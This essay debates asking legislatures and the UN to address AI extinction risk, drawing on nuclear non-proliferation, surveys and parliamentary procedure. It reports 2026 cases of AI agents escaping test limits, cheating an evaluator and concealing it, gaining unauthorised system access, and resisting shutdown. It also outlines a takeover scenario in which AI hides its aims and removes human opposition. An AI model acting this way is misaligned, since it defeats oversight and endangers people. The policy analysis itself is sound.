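# Asking Legislatures and International Bodies to Address Extinction Risk from AI, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Precedent

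## The question and the background to it

On 23 September 2026 Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, who head the advanced AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI, asked governments at the United Nations Security Council to set safeguards on the technology. Amodei said that, managed poorly, AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole". Altman said that people could "lose control of the future to AI". ABC News's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) also quoted Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister of France, which had convened the meeting. He wanted governments to regulate AI as they had once regulated the atom. But Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that the United States "totally rejects" any global scheme of control, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. The Council had discussed AI before, but the Center on International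 Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) counts this as the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems.

The quarrel raises the general question of whether anyone should ask a public body to address the chance that AI kills everyone, and if so, which body and for what. The smallest request is for an inquiry. A committee of a parliament or of the US Congress can hold a hearing, a session in which its members question witnesses on the record. A larger request is for a law. Amodei made one in June 2026, when he called for mandatory outside testing of AI models and for a government power to block those that present unacceptable risks, as the Miami Herald reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should be able to block new models*. A law could also impose a moratorium, a legal halt to an activity for a set time or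 until stated conditions are met. But a national law doesn't bind foreign developers in their own countries, and the two countries that lead in frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the United States and China, are rivals. The largest request is therefore for a treaty, which would need verification, some way, technical or otherwise, of checking that each party keeps the agreement.

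A person can support some of these requests and oppose others. Kratsios told the Council that Americans' own representatives would "legislate and regulate on the American people's behalf", so he was objecting there to the international body and left room, at least in principle, for Congress to act. That room may be small in practice, since The Indian Express reports in *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* that President Trump has argued the United States needs no new AI-specific regulations.

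### How AI could cause extinction

In this debate, extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. "Existential risk" also covers futures in which people survive but have permanently lost control. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, but Trump uses the word for AI in general. On 22 September 2026 he told the UN General Assembly that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", and he wants US government documents to say "superintelligence" instead. Kratsios spoke the next day of controls on superintelligence, by which he meant controls on AI of any kind.

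People who take extinction risk seriously tell roughly this story about how it could happen:

1. Companies build AI agents, systems that plan and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and improve them until they reach superintelligence.
2. Training leaves some of these agents with a goal that conflicts with what people want. Researchers call this misalignment. Developers do not write a model's goals down line by line; they reward behaviour that scores well, and an agent can score well by gaming the score.
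3. Companies, armies and governments give the agents access and authority, because the agents are useful.
4. An agent that is switched off cannot reach its goal, whatever the goal happens to be. A capable one therefore has reason to hide what it is doing and to resist correction. Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer correct or shut down a system that acts against their wishes.
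5. The system uses its abilities to remove human opposition, or takes resources that people need to live, and everyone dies. The means that researchers usually mention are hacking, biological weapons and the seizure of critical infrastructure, as the Los Angeles Times recounted in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

The argument depends heavily on the second step, because misalignment differs from ordinary error. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, drew this distinction in its first thematic brief, which Common Dreams quoted in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. Making a system more competent reduces the errors it makes through ignorance or bad luck, but may worsen the behavior of a system with the wrong goal, since better planning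 helps it pursue that goal. If this is right, developers cannot count on gains in capability to fix misalignment.

Several sceptics writing in 2026 disagree at this point. *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, in Breakthrough Journal, gives little credence to the idea that AI is close to consciousness or to acting on its own motivations. It warns about what governments, criminals and other groups will do with powerful tools. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, object that the text that agents write to themselves and each other reflects only what is plausible given their training data and context, and that readers should not infer intentions from it.

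The UN panel uses "goal" as shorthand for observable, goal-directed behaviour and implies no humanlike mind. A chess program, for example, steers towards checkmate without wanting anything. Consciousness is therefore probably the wrong thing to argue about. Nobody has settled the question that matters for extinction, which is whether such behaviour would persist across many situations, for months, against people trying to stop it, or appear only in badly arranged tests. Other sceptics doubt that present methods will produce superintelligence at all, and still others accept that AI could kill a great many people but think it would be very hard for it to kill everyone.

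Estimates therefore vary a great deal. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He has also said that his company is "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence, as Eastern Eye reported in *Why are companies unable to do anything*. His estimate is a personal judgement that no one can check against past cases. Reasonable people can reach very different figures. Someone who gives each of the five steps a 65 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, arrives at about 12 per cent for the whole chain, while someone who gives each step 20 per cent arrives at about 0.03 per cent. The UN panel notes that some experts find extinction plausible and others dismiss it as highly unlikely, and it says that no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues think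 even this gives the extinction story too much credit, because in their view corporate liability already gives governments enough reason to act.

### What AI agents did in 2026

The debate intensified in 2026 because AI agents escaped limits their developers had set. The best-known case involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models. Between May and July, agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated across runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide the cheating. They also compromised parts of both companies' systems. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* reports that no human directed the individual steps. The Los Angeles Times put the number of agents at 700.

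In July, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments run by outside firms and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. According to Eastern Eye, the company said the tests had deliberately left out the models' normal cybersecurity safeguards and that misconfigured environments had contributed. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, separately reported that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed public and non-public files.

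Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and co-chair of the UN panel, gives the strongest reading of how far these cases support the extinction story. In the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), he says control can fail when a system has a goal its makers did not intend, is able enough to act on it, and works in surroundings that leave it room to do so. He says all three conditions were met that summer "in a real system, not a laboratory". The Hugging Face case does support two parts of the story, since agents pursued something no one had assigned to them and concealed it. The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 had already warned of this kind of conduct. It found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions" and said some systems had resisted human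 attempts to shut them down, as Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, reported.

The evidence for anything beyond that is weaker. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and nothing in the panel's account suggests that they were seeking power over people or trying to kill anyone. OpenAI had given them hacking tasks, so their skill at hacking was to be expected. People also stopped them. Whether the episode counts as a loss of control depends partly on wording. The panel's definition covers cases in which humans cannot "reliably" direct, constrain or stop a system. A few weeks of unnoticed rule-breaking might meet that definition, but not the stricter one of agents that no one can shut down any more. The panel gives no probability or date for severe loss of control, and it adds that success in stopping this incident is no assurance about more capable agents. That is fair, but it reflects how little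 anyone knows, and it is not enough to infer a risk of human extinction from a breached website.

Tucker and colleagues offer the simplest alternative explanation, which is that the system did what OpenAI built it to do. In their view, when a company gives an agent a fixed goal, takes away the legitimate options and enforces the rules weakly, a harmful shortcut becomes the logical route, so the company is at fault. The panel partly agrees, since it calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the default interpretation of the incident. The two accounts are also closer than their tone suggests, because if harmful shortcuts are the logical route for an agent in a careless company, a more capable agent in an equally careless company will find worse ones. The critics and the panel disagree mostly about the remedy. The critics would make companies pay for the damage, while the panel is less sure that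 liability would be enough, partly because some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. Either position could give someone a reason to go to a legislature.

### The nuclear background

A nuclear bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits the nucleus of a heavy atom, which releases energy and two or three more neutrons, and these split other nuclei. Very few materials, chiefly highly enriched uranium and plutonium, can sustain this reaction in a weapon. They are called fissile materials.

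This material is the bottleneck because it is so hard to make. Only about 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (a variant of the element with a particular mass) that weapon makers need, and they usually want a concentration of around 90 per cent. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which behaves nearly identically in chemical reactions and is only about one per cent heavier, so separating the two takes long chains of fast-spinning centrifuges. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and workers must then extract it from intensely radioactive spent fuel. Both routes require expensive industrial plants, which outsiders have a fair chance of finding. The basic principles of bomb design have been public for decades. A government that wants to keep others from building a bomb can therefore focus more on controlling the material than on restricting the knowledge.

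Non-proliferation means preventing the spread of a weapon or capability to those who do not have it. For nuclear weapons it rests mainly on a treaty, an inspectorate, limits on trade and a body that can punish:

- The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), opened for signature in 1968 and in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states, forbids its other members to acquire the bomb, and promises in return access to peaceful nuclear technology and negotiations on disarmament.
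- The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes that peaceful technology and applies safeguards, the accounting, monitoring and inspections by which it checks that no one diverts nuclear material to weapons.
- Through export controls, supplier countries refuse to sell sensitive material and equipment, or sell them only under conditions.
- The Security Council can impose sanctions on a country that breaks its obligations, or authorise force against it, unless one of the Council's five permanent members casts a veto.

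The United States, Russia, Britain, France and China are the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and also the five states that the NPT recognises as nuclear powers. Anyone planning to copy this arrangement for AI has to account for the two leading AI powers both being among these five.

Such plans usually treat compute as the equivalent of fissile material. Compute is the computing power used to train or run AI, measured in chips or arithmetic operations (FLOP), and training a frontier model takes a great deal of it. The comparison is weaker for the trained model, which is a file and, unlike plutonium, can be copied. Some developers publish the numbers that make up a model, known as open weights, and anyone can then download and run it. China is one of the two leading powers, and at the Council meeting its ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models, which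 is roughly the opposite of what a non-proliferation regime would require.

### How the two subjects met

The idea of an "IAEA for AI" became familiar in politics over about eight weeks in 2023. On 22 May, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published a short text called *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought the world would probably eventually need an international authority like the IAEA that could inspect AI systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards and restrict what they deployed. It would deal only with projects above some threshold of capability or compute.

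Eight days later the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other society-wide risks "such as pandemics and nuclear war". Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, signed it, as did Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind.

People often cite the two documents together, but the nuclear comparison serves a different purpose in each. The one-sentence statement uses it to convey the size of the danger and proposes no remedy, while OpenAI's leaders used it to describe a remedy. Many people accept that AI might be as dangerous as nuclear war but doubt that inspectors could do for AI what they do for uranium.

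In June 2023, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, told reporters that he favoured the idea of an AI agency inspired by the IAEA, but that only member states could create one. On 18 July he addressed the Security Council and welcomed calls from some governments for a new UN body on similar lines. The UN's *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence* describes the meeting as the Council's first formal one on AI. Member states have not created such an agency since. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up Bengio's scientific panel, which assesses evidence but does not carry out inspections. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face incident reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as possible options but does not recommend any of them.

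## Arguments for and against asking public bodies to act

Anyone who asks a legislature or the Security Council to act on extinction risk is probably relying on some version of this argument:

1. Advanced AI could kill everyone, and nearly all of the victims would be people who never agreed to run the risk.
2. The companies that build frontier AI compete with one another, and none of them can end the danger by stopping alone.
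3. Only states can bind all of the companies.
4. Proof of the danger may come too late for anyone to act on it.

The argument is meant to show that public bodies should act before there is proof. The four premises support this conclusion only if the risk is also large enough to deserve attention and the action lowers it rather than raising it. Most of the serious objections concern these two unstated assumptions, though some critics deny one of the numbered premises.

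Few people deny that the victims of an AI catastrophe would not have consented. According to International Business Times Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and had also worked at OpenAI, accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". But a moratorium would also affect people without their consent, by delaying medicines and other benefits.

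Staff at the AI companies support the claim that no firm can stop alone. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but did not ask for a slowdown itself. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, denies that the companies need the state for this. Asked about executives who call for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down," according to Stan's *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership* (2026). He is right that no law forces a company to train a larger model. But one company's restraint does little to slow the others, and Bessent applies the same reasoning to countries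 when he says that "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese".

Whether states can bind everyone is less clear. Britain's House of Lords debated an international moratorium on superintelligence in January 2026, and the blogger lovkush collected the speeches in *A pause on superintelligent AI?*. Lord Tarassenko thought a moratorium would be unenforceable, and Baroness Neville Jones thought it impossible in the short term because the United States would not cooperate while Trump was president. Even *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty, says that halting the race would require every relevant company and government to take part. So the third premise is most plausible for states acting together, and a single legislature can achieve only part of what the premise claims.

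In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) concede that concrete evidence of an existential risk may come too late. They add that governments have to prioritise, and that no government worries much about alien invasions, for which proof might also come too late. The possibility of late proof therefore doesn't justify action on AI until someone shows that the risk from AI deserves more attention than the risk from aliens.

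### What researchers and the public think

Campaigners usually try to show this with surveys. AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers since 2016, published its fourth survey in September 2026, from responses collected in December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the organisers emailed 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and the organisers analysed 1,580 responses. The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", in the wording that *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives for the 2023 round. The median answer was 10 per cent and the mean 18.3 per cent, up from 5 per cent and 16.2 per cent in 2023.

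People often misreport this result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that building superintelligence with present methods would go catastrophically wrong, described it as roughly "a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". But the question measures existential risk, which also includes futures in which people survive but are disempowered. The probability that respondents would assign to extinction alone can be no higher than the reported figure.

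Another reason for caution is that staff at frontier companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns of a bias in the other direction, towards researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Wording also has a very large effect on the answers. Survey respondents gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but did not give the same odds for the automation of every occupation until 2098. The answers are 56 years apart, although the two events sound nearly the same. The respondents' estimates of extinction risk may be just as sensitive to wording.

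The figure of 10 per cent also appears elsewhere with other meanings, so legislators who hear it from different witnesses may be hearing about different events. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* cites a report by the MIT AI Risk Initiative in which more than 270 experts put the chance of a catastrophe within five years at 10 per cent if no one adds safeguards. The report defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 per cent chance of AI killing all humans within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", but also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it".

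Smaller surveys from the autumn of 2026 show the same spread:

- Cybernews, a technology news site, questioned 103 authors of AI papers between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 30.4 per cent found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 7.8 per cent found it not at all plausible. Nearly 40 per cent wanted frontier development slowed. Almost half nevertheless expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good.
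- Svenska Dagbladet, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 researchers and experts about extinction or a comparable permanent loss of control before 2050. As Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises the answers, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University said 60 to 80 per cent, others called the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group thought that no one knows enough to give a figure.

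Some people who have worked at the leading AI companies also give high estimates of extinction risk. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) records that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the chance of extinction at about 50 per cent, without naming a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

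The public is worried as well. In an October 2025 YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News, 53 per cent said AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). In the same poll, 85 per cent of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from September 2026, found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. These polls are better evidence about public consent than about the size of the risk, of which respondents have no special knowledge. Many people seem to want both AI products and some control over how AI develops, and a legislature is an ordinary place to ask for that.

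### Unreliable probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor think that policymakers should ignore surveys of this kind. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and argue that all three fail here. The first is induction from similar past events, which insurers use for car accidents, but no past events are much like extinction by AI. The second is deduction from a trusted model. Astronomers can extrapolate from many small asteroid impacts to rare large ones, but no one has such a model for technology and politics. The third is personal judgement, which varies enormously. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with a strong record on ordinary questions, put it at 0.38 per cent. Participants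 argued for months and were offered money for persuading others, but few changed their minds.

A good track record does not solve the problem either, and they show why with a thought experiment. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they forecast. One always reports it. The other does the same but never reports less than 1 per cent, even for a one-in-a-million event. She badly overstates rare risks, but the errors barely affect her overall score. If the lowest probability she reports is ε, the number of forecasts an observer needs to tell the two apart grows roughly as 1/ε⁴ under the logarithmic scoring rule and 1/ε⁶ under the Brier score, two standard ways to grade forecasts. With a floor of 1 per cent, that means about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier score. Nobody has made that many forecasts, so a habit of inflating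 small risks could go unnoticed indefinitely.

This argument seems right as far as it goes. It gives reason to distrust any particular number, including the very low ones. A reader who commented on the essay asked whether the same uncertainty applies to Narayanan and Kapoor's own claim that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. They cannot have much evidence for that probability either. They would presumably answer that the burden of proof falls on people who want to restrict freedom, not on people who want to leave things alone. That principle is reasonable when applied to a ban, but it is a weaker objection to a committee that wants to ask questions.

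In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn shows how to state the uncertainty explicitly. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You have evidence for a star on one side of the six, and he calls that 1/6 your Belief. Up to four sides could have stars, because only two are known to be blank. He calls that 4/6 the Plausibility of a star, and the gap between the two numbers represents ignorance.

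An expert who puts the risk of extinction at 25 per cent might have strong evidence, with a quarter of it pointing to extinction and three quarters against. Or she might have almost none, say 0.001 for extinction and 0.003 against, with the remaining 0.996 unknown. Her estimate would still be 25 per cent, because 0.001 is a quarter of the evidence she has. In the second case extinction is highly plausible (0.997) because there is so little evidence against it, even though almost none supports it. Lohn suggests that policymakers ask separately how strong the evidence is for a catastrophe and against it. If the evidence is mostly missing, this favours research and testing over either a ban or inaction.

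The agent incidents of 2026, which happened after Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, add evidence on whether agents break rules and conceal it, but they don't help anyone choose between a 1 per cent and a 10 per cent estimate of extinction risk.

### Distraction from present harms

Other critics could accept all four premises and still object to asking public bodies to act, because attention is limited. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", a line that *Big bang, low bar* criticizes. A House of Lords committee agreed in part. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, it called fears for human existence exaggerated and said that they must not distract policymakers, though it would not rule out catastrophe.

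Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risk distracts ordinary readers from AI's immediate harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines and short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, or how large their impact would be, with some differences between the experiments.

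Headlines about existential risk raised ratings of AI's capability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. Concern about immediate harms did not consistently fall. Whichever headlines people had read, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and rated immediate harms as more likely. The second study showed some sign of distraction, as people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this just missed significance after correction for the number of tests. The third and largest study found no such drop.

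In experiments, reading about extinction does not seem to make people stop caring about bias or job losses. This is useful evidence, but critics often worried about institutions, which the experiments did not test. A committee has a fixed number of sitting days, and a regulator that hires biosecurity specialists may hire fewer people who understand discrimination in lending. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention. Nobody appears to have measured these effects.

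The present harms of AI and the risk of extinction also overlap. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that harms from existing systems can magnify other existential risks. For instance, a public that cannot agree on basic facts will handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis less well. Some measures, such as compulsory incident reports, would help with both. The objection that extinction risk distracts from present harms is strongest against requests such as a ban on training more capable models, which would do little for someone whom an existing system has wrongly refused a loan.

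### Whether governments would make things worse

The remaining objections concern whether public action would help. Sceptics told TVW that talk of doomsday could produce rules that favour large companies over small ones. As in other industries, a licence that costs $20 million to obtain would put a company with ten employees out of business but only inconvenience one with billions in revenue. This makes it suspicious when the largest companies ask for rules.

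But a warning can be true even if it is self-serving. The design of the rule matters more, and a law that applies only above a high compute threshold would not affect most small developers. The objection that companies' warnings are self-serving applies best to licensing. A ban on new frontier models would hurt the leading companies most directly, though it would also protect their lead if it kept every company at its current level.

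Incumbents have less to gain from an inquiry, and may have something to lose. In 2026, four researchers from METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that AI development there was moving very roughly twice as fast as in previous years. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it called proprietary. METR depends on the company's cooperation, but a legislature can compel answers. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, wants the new US Congress to question company staff under oath. He would ask how much compute they are using to train current models, and whether they have left any safety tests unpublished because the results were embarrassing. This should appeal to people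 who distrust the companies, even if they dismiss the risk of extinction.

Kratsios raised a different problem at the Security Council in September 2026. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, according to The Indian Express. He wanted the Council and similar bodies to share best practices instead of setting up global rules. He was talking about international bodies, but the principle sounds general. If it is, it also applies to Congress and to AI companies. Scher told TVW that these companies aim to build systems far smarter than people and that "we don't know how to do that safely".

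Governments sometimes regulate things that no one fully understands. Drug regulators approve medicines whose mechanism is unknown, because they can test whether patients get better. This works only where a good test exists, and it is not clear that one exists for loss of control, since a capable system might behave well only during tests. Kratsios's objection is therefore a fair warning against detailed technical rules, but it is close to self-defeating as an argument against hearings, because questioning experts is one of the main ways legislators learn about a subject.

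Warnings might also speed up the AI race. An official who hears that a technology could overpower humanity may conclude that his own country should get it first. Something like this may have happened inside the industry. Coxon said that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well but are "locked in a race to get there first". The evidence from governments is weaker. Trump told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, but in the same speech he derided claims that AI could "kill us all", as MeriTalk reported. He seems to want the race for the growth and power it promises, and he would probably want it even if no one had ever mentioned extinction. A warning that stresses power encourages racing more than one that stresses loss of control, since a country gains nothing from being the first to build a system it cannot control.

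The last objection, perhaps the most serious for anyone who wants strong measures, is that they would concentrate power. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks that fears of an AI takeover are overblown and that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get most of what they read through AI. A government that can decide who trains large models has a great deal of power over information. A worldwide moratorium would also need some authority to monitor the world's large computers, and future governments would inherit that authority whether or not they deserved it.

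Supporters of controls can reply that doing nothing also concentrates power, in a handful of companies and whatever officials they cooperate with. TVW notes that American developers already let intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release, under a voluntary partnership. A statute could put such an arrangement under courts and public rules, but it might not, so LeCun's worry is a good reason to read the text before supporting it.

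### A cost threshold and its faults

Some people try to avoid most of this argument with arithmetic. Economists often value safety measures with the value of a statistical life. If a million people would each pay $13 for a measure that prevents one expected death among them, the value is $13 million. Assume that figure and a world population of 8.2 billion. The loss from extinction is then

$13 million × 8.2 billion ≈ $1.07 × 10¹⁷,

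and this leaves out everyone who might have been born later. A measure pays for itself if its cost is smaller than this loss multiplied by the amount by which it lowers the probability of extinction. Dividing the cost by the loss gives the smallest reduction that would be worth it:

| Measure | Assumed cost | Reduction in extinction risk that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | $1 million | about 1 in 10¹¹ |
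| Licensing law | $10 billion | about 1 in 10.7 million |
| Moratorium | $1 trillion | about 1 in 107,000 |

These reductions are absolute, so a moratorium that lowered the risk from 1 per cent to 0.999 per cent would meet the threshold. Almost nobody could oppose a moratorium on this calculation, which is a reason to be suspicious of the calculation.

One objection is that the same reasoning justifies almost anything. A $1 million inquiry into alien invasion also passes if it lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 10¹¹, and no one can show that it wouldn't. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this style of argument to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes even a tiny chance that God exists decisive. Their thought experiment shows that the required precision is out of reach. If the number of forecasts needed grows as 1/ε⁴, detecting a forecaster who never goes below 1 in 100,000, which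 is close to the moratorium's threshold, would take something like 10²⁰ forecasts. The dollar figure is also strange, at several hundred times what the world economy produces in a year. Economists derive the value of a statistical life from what people pay to avoid small risks to themselves, so it may mean very little when applied to everyone at once.

The calculation also leaves out the possibility that a measure raises the risk. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a moratorium lowers extinction risk by one percentage point, and a 49.9 per cent chance that it raises the risk by the same amount, perhaps because it drives research into secret military programmes. The expected reduction is 0.01 × (0.500 − 0.499), or 1 in 100,000, and the moratorium just passes. If the two chances are equal, the expected benefit is zero, for a cost of $1 trillion. The decision therefore depends on a difference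 of a tenth of a percentage point between the two chances, and no one knows the likely effect of an untried policy that precisely.

Finally, the threshold is only how large an effect has to be, and nobody has measured the effect of any inquiry, licence or ban on extinction risk. Even a baseline is hard to define. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that AI companies try to make their systems controllable anyway, because customers want products that follow instructions, so there is no clear picture of a world without precautions to compare against.

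A licensing law needs stronger evidence than an inquiry, and a ban needs stronger evidence still, partly because of their cost and partly because of how hard each would be to undo. For an inquiry, it is probably enough that informed people disagree and that companies hold evidence the public cannot see. A licensing law needs some ground for thinking that tests can distinguish dangerous models from safe ones, and that the law's benefit outweighs the advantage it gives incumbents. A ban needs good evidence that the danger is severe, that milder measures would fail, and that enough developers would obey to make the world safer. Lord Tarassenko took roughly this view in the House of Lords. He rejected a moratorium, supported a commission to investigate superintelligence, and wanted the government to consult on whether the law should compel companies to open their models to safety testing.

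## How a parliamentary committee hearing works and what past hearings produced

An inquiry is the smallest of these requests, but it can take more than a year, and much of its value depends on procedure that few people outside a parliament follow. Press accounts also tend to confuse it with other events at which politicians hear about AI:

| Event | Who speaks | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Committee inquiry | Outside experts, companies and ministers answer members' questions | Usually a report, to which the government replies |
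| Floor debate | Members make speeches and a minister answers | Often nothing, unless members vote |
| Oral question | A member questions a minister for a few minutes | Nothing formal |
| Event hosted by members | Campaigners or companies talk to whoever attends | Nothing, and there is usually no official record |

Of these, only an inquiry lets members question outsiders on the record and publish conclusions that the government has to answer. A headline about Parliament "debating" extinction may refer only to short speeches by a dozen members.

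### The stages of an inquiry

Committees usually choose their own subjects, so someone who wants an inquiry has to persuade a handful of members and doesn't need the government's consent. The Canadian House of Commons' Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics (2025), for example, passed a motion to study AI, "the challenges it poses, and how it should be regulated". But the subject has to fit the committee's remit, and few parliaments have a committee for catastrophic risk. Extinction risk came up before the privacy and ethics committee in Canada and a human rights committee in Britain.

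The British body, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, has six members from each House of Parliament. Its own account of its AI inquiry, in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), shows the remaining stages:

1. The committee launched the inquiry in July 2025 and called for written evidence, with a deadline of 5 September. It received over 70 submissions.
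2. It held ten oral sessions with academics, campaigners, lawyers, companies, regulators and the minister for AI. Members of such committees decide whom to invite, with advice from their staff.
3. Members questioned these witnesses in public, and Parliament published transcripts.
4. The committee agreed a report with recommendations, helped by a special adviser, Karen Yeung, who works on law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham.
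5. It published the report on 14 September 2026, and the government had two months to reply.

In the last stage, the government has to answer, but it can reject every recommendation and faces no penalty for answering late.

The power to compel answers also has limits. British committees can summon people and documents, but in practice they cannot enforce a summons on someone abroad. Mark Zuckerberg declined to appear before a Commons committee in 2018 and faced only bad publicity. Most leading AI developers outside China are American, so their executives' appearances in London or Ottawa are largely voluntary.

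Google, Microsoft and Meta sent witnesses to the human rights committee in early 2026. UK Parliament's *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* lists them as Google's global head of human rights, Microsoft's general manager of "Tech for Society", and a deputy chief privacy officer from Meta. They were sensible witnesses on privacy or discrimination, but probably not the right people to ask how a company would notice that a model was hiding something from it.

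### What the British inquiries produced

In January 2023 two Oxford researchers, Michael Cohen and Michael Osborne, gave evidence to the Commons Science and Technology Committee. Cohen said that superhuman AI could kill everyone. Osborne found some hope in the control of nuclear weapons, and thought states might control AI in a similar way if they came to see it as comparably dangerous.

The committee included existential risk in its interim report that August, as the last of twelve challenges for AI governance. It published its final report, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2024, just before a general election. By then it had been renamed the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. It supported the existing sectoral approach, in which regulators deal with AI in their own fields, such as medicine or finance, but wanted the next government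 to be ready to legislate. The sectoral approach can work for a hiring tool that discriminates, but it is less clear which regulator would deal with a system that no one can shut down.

Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety in November 2023 and set up what is now the AI Security Institute. The January witnesses probably deserve little credit for this, because ChatGPT was spreading quickly and the heads of the leading AI companies had signed the extinction statement in May.

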